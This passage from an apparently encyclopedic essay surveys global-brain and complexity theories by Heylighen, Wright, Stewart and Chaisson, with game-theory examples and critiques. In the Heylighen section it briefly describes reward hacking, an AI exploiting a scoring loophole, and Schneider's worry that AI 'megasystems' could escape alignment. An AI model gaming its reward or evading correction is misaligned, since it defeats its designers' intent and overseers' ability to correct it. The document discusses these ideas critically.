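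### Freedom inside the network

Heylighen argues that integration leads "towards increasing freedom and diversity", although comparing society to an organism raises the fear that people will become mere cells with no will of their own. He expects hierarchies to decline as individuals and organizations become more able to act independently. His favourite analogy is the traffic code, under which drivers give up the freedom to use either side of the road and in return can travel safely almost anywhere. A learning web would add links while keeping those an author had chosen, so it could help even tiny minorities find one another. A global brain in the narrow sense of an intelligent web would only give advice, and a hermit could stay out of it.

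However, Heylighen expects a global brain to spread because those who join will gain such an advantage that others must follow or be left behind. A shopkeeper is legally free to refuse to sell online, but she may lose her shop if she does. The traffic code is also an unusually easy case, because nearly everyone gains from agreeing on a side of the road and few people care which. Rules about what people may publish, or whose products a search engine lists first, benefit some people and harm others. Heylighen accepts that someone may have to change the network's rules occasionally, and suggests a supranational body that represents all users. Such a body could protect people's freedom, but it would bring back some central control.

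### Measuring a global brain

Although Heylighen rejected Russell's argument from the numbers of neurons and people, his own forecast relies partly on numbers too. He borrows a model of world population by the historian Andrey Korotayev and colleagues:

d*N*/d*t* = *a*(*bT* − *N*)*N*

d*T*/d*t* = *cNT*

*N* is the population, *T* is the level of technology, and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants. In the first equation, the population grows towards *bT*, the number of people that technology can support. In the second, technology improves faster when there are more people to invent things and more technology to build on. If the population stays close to its limit, *N* is roughly *bT*, and the second equation becomes d*T*/d*t* ≈ *bcT*². Each doubling of technology then takes half as long as the one before, so technology and population would both become infinite at a finite date.

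The model accounts for over 99 per cent of the variation in world population between 500 BC and 1962. It then fails, because people began to have smaller families. In an earlier extrapolation, published in 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues calculated that population would become infinite in 2026. The world has reached that year with just over 8 billion people. Heylighen suggests that the runaway growth has moved from population to "human potential", and takes estimates of a technological singularity around 2040 as a sign of a coming metasystem transition. He doesn't put much weight on the date. He admits that human potential may be hard to quantify, which would make it hard to check whether it follows the curve.

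Heylighen has better figures for communication. He estimates that long-distance communication has become about 100 billion times faster since couriers carried letters on horseback. But people can send errors as fast as discoveries, and he wrote in 2007 that a valuable discovery published online was likely to be buried under less relevant material.

Heylighen defines distributed intelligence as problem-solving ability that arises from coordination among many people and machines, so a direct test would have to measure problem-solving. Researchers could give new problems of equal difficulty to connected and unconnected groups, and repeat the test over many years. If the connected groups' advantage grew while their members' skills and their computers' power stayed the same, the network itself would be getting more intelligent. Nobody seems to have done this for the internet as a whole, which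 has no unconnected equivalent to serve as a control. Researchers could still track particular tasks, such as how long it takes to identify a new disease and agree on an effective response. Repeated failure to improve at these tasks would count against the theory.

In the discussion of his 2014 talk, the closest Heylighen came to offering a measurement was citing Bollen's work on Twitter, which found that a positive mood among users predicted a rise in the stock market. Heylighen called such measures "very coarse". They measure collective feeling, and a better mood may not make a group better at solving problems.

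### Goals, feelings and language models

Another participant in that discussion asked whether a collective could have a migraine. Heylighen replied that a feeling combines readiness for what might happen next with a judgement of whether it would be good or bad, and that a global brain could have the equivalent. But he also said that a laptop has no mind of its own, because it has no goals of its own and only extends its user's mind, as a telescope extends eyesight. A listener objected that the same could be true of the web. Heylighen's FAQ supports the objection, since he wrote there that the global brain is not an autonomous entity and that its goals will be those of humanity. By his own test, the global brain would extend human minds but have no mind of its own.

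Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, applies a similar test to large language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. A living thing must maintain itself or die, so natural selection has given it preferences that help it survive. For example, an animal spits out a bitter berry before the poison can kill it. A language model has no such need and takes its goals from its users' prompts. Heylighen concludes that it has no drive to preserve itself or dominate people, and that it cannot suffer. He thinks it absorbs human values from its training text, and that the real task is to ensure it applies them intelligently.

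Heylighen also rejects the argument that a superintelligent machine with almost any goal would try to gain resources and protect itself. He says no physical computer could evaluate every possible action against a complete measure of value, because there are too many combinations. But people can't do that calculation either, and many still seek money and power as a means to other ends. A system can also do harm in pursuit of a goal that someone else gave it. Heylighen himself describes reward hacking, in which an AI system exploits a loophole in its scoring to get a high score without doing what its designers intended.

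The philosopher Susan Schneider also argued, in lectures in Lisbon in 2024, that many people are becoming nodes in a global brain network. She worries that AI services from different companies may organize themselves into opaque "megasystems" that escape the usual methods of aligning AI with human values. If they do, the lack of a controller, which Heylighen associates with freedom, would make the system harder to correct.

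## Wright: history as the growth of non-zero-sum games

Robert Wright shares Heylighen's view that self-interest can lead people to cooperate, but he draws his evidence from archaeology and history instead of computer networks. *Nonzero* (2000) borrows a distinction from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In a zero-sum game, such as tennis, one player's gain is the other's loss. In a non-zero-sum game, the players can all gain or all lose. Wright's example is Apollo 13, the damaged spacecraft whose three astronauts would either all get home or all die. Most dealings between people fall in between, as when a merchant and a customer both want a sale but want different prices.

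In the book's introduction, which KurzweilAI republished in 2001 as *The Storm Before the Calm*, Wright argues that one pattern runs through history. A new technology gives people an opportunity to gain from one another. A better boat, for example, lets them reach a distant market. People then develop social arrangements that let them use the opportunity, such as money, contracts or chiefs. Society becomes larger and more complex, and produces more technology.

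Competition between societies sustains the growth of non-zero-sum games. Wright wrote, "To stay strong, a society must adopt new technologies", and added that it must reap the shared gains they offer. A king who bans the printing press to protect his own power may see his neighbours grow richer and better armed. Wright accepts that the strong often exploit the weak, but thinks that over the long run people have gained more from their dealings with one another than they have lost.

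### Salmon traps and manioc gardens

In one of his historical cases, Wright compares two groups of Native Americans. The Shoshone lived in the dry Great Basin and had little organization above the family, though a "rabbit boss" led them when they hunted with nets. The peoples of the Northwest Coast also lived by hunting, fishing and gathering, but they had huge salmon traps, smokehouses, large homes and specialist craftspeople.

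In *The Invisible Brain* (2001), a chapter of *Nonzero* that also appeared separately, Wright rejects the obvious explanation that the coast had more food, because a population tends to grow until it needs all the food there is. He also rejects the theory that people with spare time naturally use it to make things. The Kuikuru, who grew manioc in the Amazon, could have doubled or tripled their crop but preferred leisure. When Europeans arrived with goods to trade, the Kuikuru grew much more manioc. Wright concludes that a lack of trading partners, rather than a lack of ambition, had held back their production.

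People on the Northwest Coast had many trading partners. A weaver could get cedar bark from the south and copper from the north, then sell the finished robe to neighbours who found the design exotic. Because people lived close together, goods and news travelled easily. Wright calls such a population an "invisible brain" with people as its neurons. More people in contact produce more inventions, which support more people, as in the population model that Heylighen borrowed. Wright expects these local brains to keep joining until they form a single planetary one.

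Archaeological evidence seems to fit a link between population and technology. Wright puts the rate of innovation at one every 20,000 years in the Middle Paleolithic, one every 1,400 years in the Upper Paleolithic, which began about 40,000 years ago, and one every 200 years after 10,000 BC. The population grew throughout. When rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia, its few inhabitants fell behind the more numerous Australians, and explorers later found them without bone needles or boomerangs. The figures probably exaggerate the speed-up, since older tools have had longer to rot, but they still support the link.

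The Northwest Coast peoples are weaker evidence for political unification. They traded over hundreds of miles, but Wright thinks they may never quite have formed chiefdoms, which unite several villages under one leader.

### War and the poppy seed

Wright ends the chapter by asking whether economics alone can persuade groups to give up their independence, since people generally dislike taking orders. War is part of his answer. In his summary of the book, Metanexus' *Nonzero*, he distinguishes people "pulled" together by common gain from people "pushed" together by a common enemy. Greek city-states in the fifth century BC sometimes enslaved or massacred one another's citizens. The Persian threat made them need each other, and Wright thinks this is why they came to treat each other better. But Athens and Sparta, which fought Persia as allies, were at war with each other within fifty years.

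The political scientist Francis Fukuyama, who has also argued that history has a direction, agrees about the importance of war. In *Evolution's Hidden Purpose*, a review of *Nonzero*, he compares Wright's account with Hegel's view that war forces societies to develop modern institutions. But a united planet would have no outside enemy, which is also a problem for David Sloan Wilson's theory.

Wright replies that shared dangers, such as environmental disaster, can take an enemy's place. He cites an experiment by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif, who divided boys at a summer camp into two groups and made them compete for prizes. The boys rioted and kept fighting after the games ended. Sherif then gave both groups problems that threatened everyone, such as a broken-down truck and a failed water pipe, and some enemies became lasting friends. But the boys could see these problems at once and solve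 them together. Climate change is slower, and it harms some countries much more than others.

Wright thinks the chances of planetary organization are "very, very high", though he does not call it "literally inevitable". He compares humanity to a poppy seed, whose destiny is to become a poppy even though some seeds end up on bagels. A seed that doesn't become a poppy dies, and humanity could also miss its destiny because "we could blow up the world". But people know what poppy seeds become from watching countless seeds grow, while they have only one human history to observe.

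In the London Review of Books in 2000, Andrew Berry raised the problem that there is only one human history to study. Wright's answer is that the continents developed separately for thousands of years and can serve as independent trials. Cities, for example, arose separately in the Middle East, China and Central America. Berry found this interesting but thought it left the cause unknown. He argued that any city needs cooperation, just as any animal needs its liver cells to cooperate, so the claim that cooperation leads to complexity is "little more than a truism". The separate continents also show only that villages can grow into cities and states, not what a planet full of states will become.

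The forecast is also easier to satisfy than it sounds. Wright wrote that globalization had already given social organization "planetary breadth." If trade and telecommunications are enough to fulfill the forecast, it had come true by the time he published it, and it leaves open whether states will unite.

### A bargain between two villages

*Nonzero* uses the prisoner's dilemma to explain why people may fail to take a shared gain. For example, a fishing village and a farming village might each earn 3 a year on their own. They agree to exchange dried fish for grain, and if both keep the bargain, each earns 5. But the goods travel in closed sacks, so either village could send sand instead. If only one cheats, it earns 6 and the other earns 1. If both cheat, they trade nothing of value and each earns 3. The table lists the fishers' earnings first.

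| | Farmers keep the bargain | Farmers cheat |
|---|---|---|
| **Fishers keep the bargain** | 5, 5 | 1, 6 |
| **Fishers cheat** | 6, 1 | 3, 3 |

The fishers earn more by cheating whatever the farmers do. They earn 6 instead of 5 if the farmers are honest, and 3 instead of 1 if the farmers cheat. The farmers face the same choice. Both villages therefore cheat and earn 3 each, although they would have earned 5 each if both had been honest. Promising to be honest does not help, because there is no penalty for breaking the promise.

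Repeated trade can solve the problem. Suppose that each village will stop trading for good if the other cheats, and that after every exchange there is a probability *p* of another. A cheat gains 1 now but loses 2 on every exchange that would have followed. The expected number of later exchanges is *p*/(1 − *p*), so honesty pays if

2*p*/(1 − *p*) ≥ 1, or *p* ≥ 1/3.

The villages need only a one in three chance of trading again for cooperation to be worthwhile. The political scientist Robert Axelrod showed that this kind of cooperation can develop without formal communication. According to a passage from *Nonzero* quoted in *Trust and Communication* (2002), it works in a small society as long as the same players keep meeting.

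Communication matters more when the same partners don't trade repeatedly. A fishing village with fifty customers could cheat each of them once by selling them sand. If the first victim warns the other 49, the village loses all its later trade.

Enforcement changes the payoffs. If both villages accept a chief who fines every cheat 2.5, cheating an honest partner earns 3.5, compared with 5 for honesty, and cheating a dishonest one earns 0.5, compared with 1 for honesty. Honesty is therefore always better. With a fine of only 1.5, honesty is still better against an honest partner (5 compared with 4.5), but cheating is better against a dishonest one (1.5 compared with 1). The villages then also need to talk, because each will be honest only if it expects the other to be.

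This helps explain why Wright expects government to grow along with trade. But the chief could charge each village 1.9 a year and still leave it with 3.1, slightly more than it would earn alone. FEE's *Nonzero* (2001), a review from a free-market foundation, points out that Wright himself considers the possibility that trade creates the wealth first and political institutions arise afterwards to take some of it. The reviewer argues that, if so, people should resist the movement of power to global institutions, and that Wright never resolves this difficulty.

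### Trade without union

The villages can also do without the chief. If they expect to keep trading, each can earn 5 a year indefinitely without merging. The trading towns of the Hanseatic League, which Wright mentioned in his lecture *Technology and Interdependence* (2003), fought off pirates together but kept their own governments. The anthropologist Luke Glowacki argues in *The evolution of peace* (2022) that humans are the only species with lasting, mutually beneficial relationships between unrelated social groups. If people are unusually good at cooperating across borders, they have less reason to abolish those borders.

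Game theory does not determine what form cooperation will take, either. Fukuyama pointed out that most games have several stable outcomes, and players may settle on a bad one. A dictatorship and a constitutional democracy can both provide public services, but life under them is very different. He agreed that cooperation has grown over thousands of years, but thought societies could get stuck for generations. He also thought a planetary government might come only after a nuclear war or another catastrophe, and might be "a giant police state". Wright had acknowledged that future political systems could allow more freedom or less.

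Interdependence also makes it easier for everyone to lose together. Suppose each of two villages has a one in ten chance of ruin in any year, independently of the other. The chance that both are ruined in the same year is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. Now suppose they specialize so much that the ruin of either one ruins both. The chance rises to 1 − (0.9 × 0.9), or 19 per cent. Trade can also make people safer if the partners are able to cover for each other, as when a village with a full barn feeds one with an empty barn.

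Wright knows that non-zero-sum games can end badly. He lists contagious economic downturns, pollution and nuclear war among the dangers that nations now share, and he expects these to push nations towards joint government. But they could also destroy the societies he expects to unite, and his theory gives no way to tell which will happen first.

Other critics worried about what joint government would involve. Pierre Lemieux, reviewing *Nonzero* for the Independent Institute, a libertarian research organization, objected to the book's international inspectors, who might search a person's freezer for anthrax. Wright quoted the line in Orwell's *1984* that the individual is only a cell, and added that "we'll have chosen the life of a cell". Lemieux answered with the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that people, unlike cells, do not have fixed places in the whole.

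### AI in the planetary brain

Wright returned to the planetary brain in *The God Test*, published in June 2026, which treats artificial intelligence as a threshold in the history of the planet as well as of technology. Engineers once expected to describe human thought precisely and copy it into a machine. Instead, they trained language models to predict text, and the models developed their own ways of representing meaning, some of which resemble structures in the human mind. Wright concludes that people have built "machines that invent machines that think", and expects much more progress from the same method.

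Teilhard's noosphere was a brain whose neurons were human brains. Wright now expects a global brain whose "neurons increasingly consist not just of human brains but of AIs", in a passage that Anil Ananthaswamy quotes in his Undark review. A language model has absorbed knowledge from a vast number of people, so Wright considers each one a brain of brains, and a network of them "a brain of brains of brains". Heylighen argued that a global brain needs members who make different choices, but if millions of its neurons are copies of a few models, they may make the same mistakes.

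Wright leaves open whether a global brain would be conscious. He argues in *Nonzero* that nobody could tell, because nobody can observe another being's experience. This makes a conscious global brain hard to rule out, but it isn't a reason to expect one.

The title of one chapter in *The God Test*, "The Singularity and the Singleton", combines the idea of an AI that rapidly improves itself with Bostrom's term for a world with a single highest decision-maker. Wright told Alan Rozenshtein on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (2026) that he fears a single world power because a totalitarian world state, unlike a dictatorship in one country, would have no rivals abroad. He therefore prefers the term "global governance" to "world government", which suggests more centralization to him. He wants governance to stay as decentralized as possible, with every nation keeping a say, and to go no further than the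 technology requires. Agreements between the United States and China could provide much of this governance.

He still thinks some international control is necessary, because no country can protect itself on its own from an AI-designed germ or a hacking program that copies itself across borders. Each country needs to know what the others are building, and he expects this to be harder to check than nuclear weapons. Formal inspections would help, but he also wants "organic transparency", the knowledge countries gain about each other when they are closely involved with each other and on good terms.

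The race to build a superintelligent machine is one of Wright's examples of a game that both sides could lose. He draws on the paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and a co-author. If two superpowers both believe the winner will dominate the world, the one slightly behind has a motive to attack before it is too late, and both countries in this race have nuclear weapons. Wright would like neither country to dominate AI, so his recent position favours cooperation in a multipolar world and treats unification under one power as a danger.

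### Can a common threat unite humanity?

Wright calls AI a "big common threat" that could bring humanity together. *The New Republic*'s reviewer sympathized with his politics but replied that nuclear weapons have threatened everyone for over 80 years without making people wiser or more cooperative. George Scialabba (2026) made a similar objection in *UnHerd*. He thought the case for international governance of AI was obvious, but so was the case for nuclear disarmament 60 years ago and for controlling greenhouse gases 30 years ago.

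Common dangers have produced somewhat more cooperation than these reviewers suggest. The United States and the Soviet Union signed treaties that limited their nuclear weapons, and Wright's 2003 lecture cited the 1987 agreement to protect the ozone layer. But the countries that signed remained independent, so these agreements are poor evidence that a common danger will unite them.

The New Republic also called Wright's view of evolution "mostly hokum". It objected, much as Medawar had to Teilhard, that evolution has no general direction towards complexity or intelligence. Wright had answered part of this objection in his Metanexus summary. He claims that the most complex species tend to become more complex over time, not that every lineage does. He also points out that abilities such as flight and eyesight have evolved many times. He thinks this direction may be evidence of a purpose, but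 that idea is harder to test.

Wright's proposals for handling AI persuaded fewer reviewers than his account of its importance. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* found the advice "underwhelming" compared with the talk of cosmic stakes and wanted more detail about policy, but accepted that fear of an AI disaster might unite people. Jacobin's *The Soul of AI and the Future of Humankind* called for scepticism and democratic control instead of accommodation with AI. Ananthaswamy saw a "curious dissonance" between Wright's hope that AI models could teach people to understand their opponents and his fear that people will let the same models think for them.

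Rozenshtein had already pressed Wright on whether cooperation with China was possible, in an interview recorded shortly before the book came out. Rozenshtein said that even the strongest hawks would like to cooperate if they could. Wright agreed that cooperation would take a fundamental change in how people see other countries, and did not claim that the change was bound to happen. He recommended that people practise seeing their own country as others see it, and said that meditation had helped him do so. Rozenshtein, who admired Wright's earlier book on Buddhism, said he wanted this to work but was worried.

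## Stewart: selection for managed cooperation on a larger scale

In Wright's account of trade, a chief who fines cheats is one of several possible solutions. John Stewart thinks complex cooperation always needs someone or something to do that job. In *Evolution's Arrow*, Stewart (2000) argued that evolution keeps producing larger cooperative groups because they outcompete smaller ones. He expected the process to reach planetary scale and then continue into space. In *Towards a general theory of the major cooperative evolutionary transitions*, Stewart (2020) calls the explanation Management Theory.

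Stewart later joined a research group at Heylighen's university, the Free University of Brussels, but the two men disagree about control. Heylighen sees a market as controlling itself, whereas Stewart thinks it depends on a ruler who punishes theft and enforces contracts.

### Why free riders win

Suppose ten farmers share an irrigation ditch that needs clearing every year. Each farmer who helps puts in work worth 1 and adds 3 to the harvest, which all ten share equally. If everyone helps, each gains (10 × 3)/10 − 1 = 2. If one farmer stays at home while the other nine work, he gains (9 × 3)/10 = 2.7 and they gain 1.7 each. A helper gives up 1 and gets back 0.3 from his own work, so staying at home is better by 0.7 whatever the others do. If all ten reason this way, nobody clears the ditch and everyone gains 0.

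Stewart argues that molecules, cells and companies face the same barrier. A firm that trains apprentices, for example, may lose them to rivals that spend nothing on training.

Biologists have two well-known explanations of how animals overcome the barrier to cooperation, and Stewart finds both too limited. The first is that animals help their relatives, as Hamilton's rule describes. A brother or sister has only a 50 per cent chance of sharing a particular gene through descent, so the help must benefit the relative at least twice as much as it harms the helper. The second is that animals return favours. Vampire bats give blood to hungry companions that have fed them before, which is useful because a young bat finds no food about one night in three. This works because the bats roost together for long periods and can refuse to feed a cheat. Favours are much harder to track when one action, such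 as clearing a ditch, benefits many others at once.

A fine of 1 solves the farmers' problem, because a farmer who stays at home now gains 2.7 − 1 = 1.7, less than the 2 she would get by helping. Any fine above 0.7 would be enough, however many of the others help.

But somebody has to collect the fines, and suppose this costs 3 a year. A farmer who did this would spend 3 and gain only 2 from the clear ditch, while her neighbours gained 2 each for no extra effort. Stewart concludes that an ordinary member cannot do it. The group needs a manager, meaning an entity powerful enough to reward and punish the members and take a share of what they produce. A manager who charged each farmer 0.5 would collect 5, spend 3 on enforcement and keep 2, and each farmer would still gain 1.5.

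### From molecules to kings

In Stewart's account, managers usually begin as plunderers. His earliest example is a mixture of proteins on the young Earth, in which each protein speeds up the formation of another, so that the whole mixture reproduces. A protein that helps the mixture will still disappear if nothing speeds up its own formation, and other molecules can use up ingredients while contributing nothing.

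RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, was larger and more stable than the proteins. Stewart suggests that RNA molecules drifted from one mixture to another, using up the ingredients. Some happened to speed up the reactions that supplied what they needed, and these did better by staying where they were. They could also support useful proteins and divert ingredients away from free riders. When RNA molecules in the same cell competed, joining them into a single chromosome gave them all the same fate. In a later paper Stewart used this idea to explain why every living cell has genes that manage its metabolism.

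This sequence is hard to check. Andrew Smith, a writer with a background in molecular biology, shares many of Stewart's views, but he points out in *Evolution's Quiver* that isolated chemical networks of this kind no longer exist in nature, probably because cells outcompeted them.

The evidence is better for mitochondria, the parts of a complex cell that release energy. They descend from free-living bacteria, and a bacterium that bred quickly and left its host would have done better than one that stayed to help. Stewart thinks the crucial step was that host cells stopped the bacteria from leaving. He describes mitochondria as "enslaved and lobotomised" because the cell's nucleus has since taken over many of their genes and controls how they reproduce.

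Even so, some conflict remains. Mitochondria are usually inherited only through the mother, and in some hermaphrodite plants, mitochondria suppress pollen and increase the number of seeds. This fits Stewart's view that cooperation breaks down where control is weak. It doesn't show that control came first, because the partners may have cooperated for a long time before the nucleus took over the mitochondrial genes.

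Kings arose in a similar way, according to Stewart. After farming began about 10,000 years ago, villages had stores of food worth stealing. As more bands of raiders appeared, each found less to take. A band could then do better by settling in one village, keeping other raiders out and taking a share of every harvest. It now had a reason to pay for irrigation and punish thieves, because it could take more from a richer village, and so it managed the villagers much as they managed their crops and animals.

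Researchers disagree about how human hierarchies began. *A theory of leadership in human cooperative groups* (Hooper, Kaplan and Boone, 2010) describes two types of model, one of which equates hierarchy with coercion and exploitation. Stewart's raiders fit that model at first, so he has to explain why they would come to serve the people they rule.

### Rules carried inside each member

Stewart accepts that early hunting bands cooperated without rulers, as the cells of a human body do, but he argues that internal controls manage the members of such groups. In a tribe, these controls are moral beliefs that everyone learns, including the beliefs that people should punish cheats and teach the same rules to their children. In a beehive, they are inherited behaviours, such as worker bees eating the eggs of other workers, which leaves reproduction to the queen. In *The Trajectory of Evolution and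 Its Implications for Humanity*, Stewart (2019) describes internal management as "just as controlling and coercive" as a central ruler.

For bodies, Stewart gives most of the credit to the two mechanisms described earlier: setting germ cells aside early and starting each generation from a single cell.

Including internal managers lets the theory cover many more cases but also makes it harder to test. Stewart counts kings, genes and moral codes as managers, and says that individuals who band together to control cheats have formed one too. It is difficult to imagine a cooperative group without a manager in this sense. He does make a more definite prediction, that each new level of organization should begin with powerful management, and he suggests testing the mechanism with simulations.

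Turney (2021), in *Major Cooperative Transitions and Management Theory in the Game of Life*, simulated cooperation between patterns on a grid of squares that switch on and off according to fixed rules. The patterns could join together, and some acted as productive "workers" while others acted as "managers". Pairs of workers were productive but less stable, while pairs of managers were stable but unproductive. Over time, most of the successful partnerships combined a manager with a worker. This supports Stewart's theory, but only in a simple, abstract model. According to *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (2022), whether one general theory can explain every major transition is still an open question for philosophers of science.

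### What restrains the manager

Like the chief of the two trading villages, a manager could charge each farmer 1.9 of their 2 and still leave them slightly better off. Stewart's main answer is that groups compete. A village whose manager takes 0.5 has 1.5 per farmer left for children, tools and weapons, compared with only 0.1 in a village whose manager takes 1.9. If the two villages fight, the greedy manager will probably lose everything. Similarly, early cells with harmful RNA died out.

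Stewart admits that this restraint has weakened as human societies have become larger and fewer. The threat of revolt still limits what rulers can take, but he observes that revolutions often install rulers with the same interests as the old ones. Elections help, though he thinks they leave too much power with the rich. He cites a 1992 survey in which 80 per cent of US citizens said their country was run for the rich.

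His remedy is a "vertical market" in government, in which companies would design laws, taxes or pollution controls and sell them to the people who would benefit. If a majority of those people agreed to buy, all of them would have to pay, and in most cases anyone harmed would receive compensation. Companies could then make money only from rules that people wanted. But before the first sale, some authority would have to decide who benefits and make them pay, and that authority would need restraining too. Stewart replies that people could buy improvements to the market's own rules, but they could do so only if the market already worked.

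### Cooperation and the capacity to adapt

In *The Evolutionary Manifesto*, Stewart (2008) identifies two trends in evolution: the growing scale of cooperation and the growth of "evolvability", the ability to discover effective adaptations. A genetic change can be tested only when an organism reproduces, but an animal that learns can try out several changes in a day. People can also imagine the results of an action before they take it, and can teach others what they discover.

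A tribe with rigid beliefs may cooperate closely but fail to adapt, for example by planting the same crop after the climate has changed. Stewart thinks that societies with rulers replaced such tribes largely because the tribes' shared moral rules suppressed new ideas. To protect the Earth from an asteroid, people would need both the knowledge to design a defence and an organization large enough to build it.

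The two trends Stewart lists vary between his works. The abstract of his 2014 paper, reproduced in *Does Evolution Have a Direction?* (2014), pairs integration with diversification, meaning the spread of life into new environments.

A single planetary organization might strengthen cooperation but make humanity less adaptable, because fewer independent societies would be trying different ways of living. Stewart wants global governance to restrict people as little as possible, partly to keep them inventive.

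### A step that people must choose

In *Evolution's Arrow*, Stewart called global governance inevitable. He argued that companies move to countries with lower wages, taxes and safety standards, so a country that raises its standards loses business. Countries therefore undercut one another, and only a world authority could set a minimum for all of them. He believed the misery of global markets would make global governance inevitable, as the misery of nineteenth-century markets had done for the welfare state, and that the only uncertainty was how much misery would come first.

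Misery may make people want a world authority without giving anyone the power to create one. RNA and the raiding bands were already stronger than those they came to manage, but nobody has that kind of power over every state. Stewart expected voters to push their governments to jointly create a global authority, and saw the European Union as a small-scale example.

By 2019 Stewart was writing that there is "no guarantee" of success and that human civilization might end this century. Competition between groups drove the earlier steps, but a planetary organization would have no rivals on Earth. He concluded that people must understand the direction of evolution and deliberately carry it forward, which he calls intentional evolution. The resulting organization would manage nations, ecosystems and technology, including artificial intelligence, and could set its own goals. Stewart compares life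 on Earth to an embryo that, after a certain stage, will develop further only if it realizes that it is developing and chooses to continue.

On this view, unification is no longer inevitable, and Stewart claims only that humanity must unite if it wants to survive indefinitely. He considers this as certain as the rule that people who want to live should not swallow poison. But the need for unity is less well established than the danger of poison, because it depends on his theory and on the assumption that nothing else would work. Independent states might be able to control nuclear weapons or deflect an asteroid by agreement.

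The theory also makes it hard to see why enough people would choose unity. A campaigner for global governance gives up her own time for something that would benefit everyone, like a farmer who clears the ditch while others stay at home. Stewart answers that people can learn to overcome their inherited motives and find satisfaction in serving evolution's future. Some may do so, but he explained every earlier step without relying on such selflessness.

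### Bacteria and the limits of integration

Bacteria have flourished for about 3.5 billion years, mostly without joining anything larger. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould used their success to argue that evolution has no general tendency to progress. Stewart, in *A Wider Perspective on Evolution*, replies that many bacteria have joined larger organisms, including the ancestors of mitochondria and those that live in the human gut. Others have not joined because cells usually have to touch to cooperate, and a clump of cells is too big for the spaces between grains of soil. He expects people to manage more of these bacteria, as they already do when they make cheese and yoghurt.

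Smith agrees with Stewart that a planetary form of life may be emerging, but calls it the "leading edge" of evolution and not its overall direction. He thinks bacteria survive alongside complex organisms for reasons similar to those that keep bicycles in use alongside cars. Bicycles are cheaper and can go where cars can't.

Smith, in *How Inclusive Is Evolution?*, adds that Stewart's overall direction would require humans to control every species on Earth, but humans would probably leave harmless ones alone. He also doubts that managing a species makes it a full member of society. People became more intelligent as their societies grew more complex, but farm horses are not noticeably more intelligent than wild ones. Smith thinks the trend looks inevitable only in hindsight, because human ancestors were once so few that a change in their environment could have wiped them out.

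These objections weaken the claim that all life is moving in one direction more than they weaken the forecast that human societies will unite, which could come true even if most bacteria stayed in the soil. Stewart's explanation of the soil bacteria is a greater problem for that forecast. It implies that groups grow only when the benefits of cooperation outweigh the burden of organizing it, a condition he states explicitly in the *Manifesto*. He argues that a larger scale always brings further benefits, but the burden may grow faster. The burden of governing two hundred countries with different languages and interests might outweigh the benefits. West, Fisher and colleagues (2015), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, note that "not all cooperative groups are en route to major transitions", and nation-states may be among those that are not.

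## Chaisson and Big History: rising energy flow as a measure of complexity

Big History is an academic subject that combines the formation of galaxies, stars, planets, life and human societies into one narrative of growing complexity over about 14 billion years. It starts with the Big Bang, whereas Wright starts with bands of hunters and Stewart with molecules. The historians David Christian and Fred Spier wrote two of its best-known books. *Pierre Teilhard de Chardin* describes Teilhard as one of the first thinkers to treat the whole sequence as a single process.

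The American astrophysicist Eric Chaisson tried to measure this growth in complexity. He calls his subject "cosmic evolution" because he thinks Big History concentrates too much on the events that led to humans. In *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* (Chaisson, 2014), he compares the history of the universe to a 14-minute film in which people appear within the last second. He writes about complexity rather than world government, but if complexity has been rising since the Big Bang, a more integrated planet might seem the natural next stage.

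### Power divided by mass

Biologists have no agreed measure of complexity. Counting genes gives odd results, since a human has about 22,300, a banana 37,000 and an apple 57,000. Chaisson (2015), in *Energy Flows in Low-entropy Complex Systems*, argues that energy is a better guide. A star would collapse without energy flowing through it, and an animal that stops eating dies. Total energy would rank any star far above any flower, so Chaisson divides by mass. The result is the energy rate density:

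Φ = *P* / *m*

*P* is the power (energy per second) flowing through a system, and *m* is the system's mass. Astronomers often measure energy in ergs, each one ten-millionth of a joule. One watt per kilogram equals 10,000 ergs per second per gram.

The Sun gives out 4 × 10³³ ergs per second and has a mass of 2 × 10³³ grams, so its energy rate density is 2 ergs per second per gram. An average adult weighs 65 kilograms and eats about 2,800 kilocalories a day, or 136 watts. That is 2.1 watts per kilogram, or about 21,000 ergs per second per gram, roughly ten thousand times the Sun's value.

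Chaisson's approximate values rise from galaxies to societies:

| System | Energy rate density (ergs per second per gram) |
|---|---|
| Milky Way, including dark matter | 0.1 |
| Sun | 2 |
| Plants | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| Animals | 5,000 to 100,000 |
| Human brain | 200,000 |
| Modern society | 500,000 |

Some of these values are uncertain. Chaisson's figure for the brain, for example, was nearly a million in 2014. He puts more weight on the overall pattern, in which systems that appeared later tend to have higher values. He also finds a rise within human history, from about 40,000 for hunter-gatherers to 2 million for the most technological societies. He explains the pattern as a kind of selection, in which systems that can use a suitable amount of energy tend to survive, while others are starved by too little or destroyed by too much.

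### What is the mass of a society?

For modern society, Chaisson starts with 7.3 billion people who use 19 trillion watts. His answer of 500,000 implies a mass of about 380 million tonnes, or 52 kilograms per person. That is a plausible average weight for a population that includes children, so the mass must consist of human bodies alone. But most of the energy flows through engines, furnaces and buildings. Solis (2023), in *Reexamining "Free Energy Rate Density" as a Complexity Metric*, reports that Chaisson's 2001 book, *Cosmic Evolution*, left out buildings and roads.

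Including them changes the result enormously. By one estimate, everything people have built and not yet thrown away weighs about 1.1 trillion tonnes, or 1.1 × 10¹⁸ grams. Society's power is 1.9 × 10²⁰ ergs per second, so

Φ = (1.9 × 10²⁰) / (1.1 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 170.

This is roughly 200, far below Chaisson's range for plants. Small errors would not change this conclusion. Even with the energy in people's food included, the answer is only about 180, and including their bodies adds less than 0.1 per cent to the mass. Society would reach 900, the value Chaisson's book gives for an average plant, only if the estimate of built mass were more than five times too high.

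The recalculation also reverses the trend within human history. Hunter-gatherers own very little, so counting their possessions would hardly alter their value of 40,000. Modern society would score far lower than hunter-gatherers because the calculation would include the mass of its concrete.

Chaisson does not seem to have answered this calculation, but he could say that a road is inert and should not count. Makarieva, Nefiodov and Li (2020), in *Life's Energy and Information*, make a similar point about trees. Most of the world's plant mass is wood, which uses almost no energy. They compare dividing a plant's energy use by the mass of its wood to dividing a civilization's energy use by the mass of its buildings.

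The same rule should then apply to plants and societies. Counting inert material for both gives society a score of about 170 and the world's plants about 600, while excluding it from both gives society 500,000 and green leaves about 10,000. Whether society ranks above plants therefore depends on whether inert material is counted.

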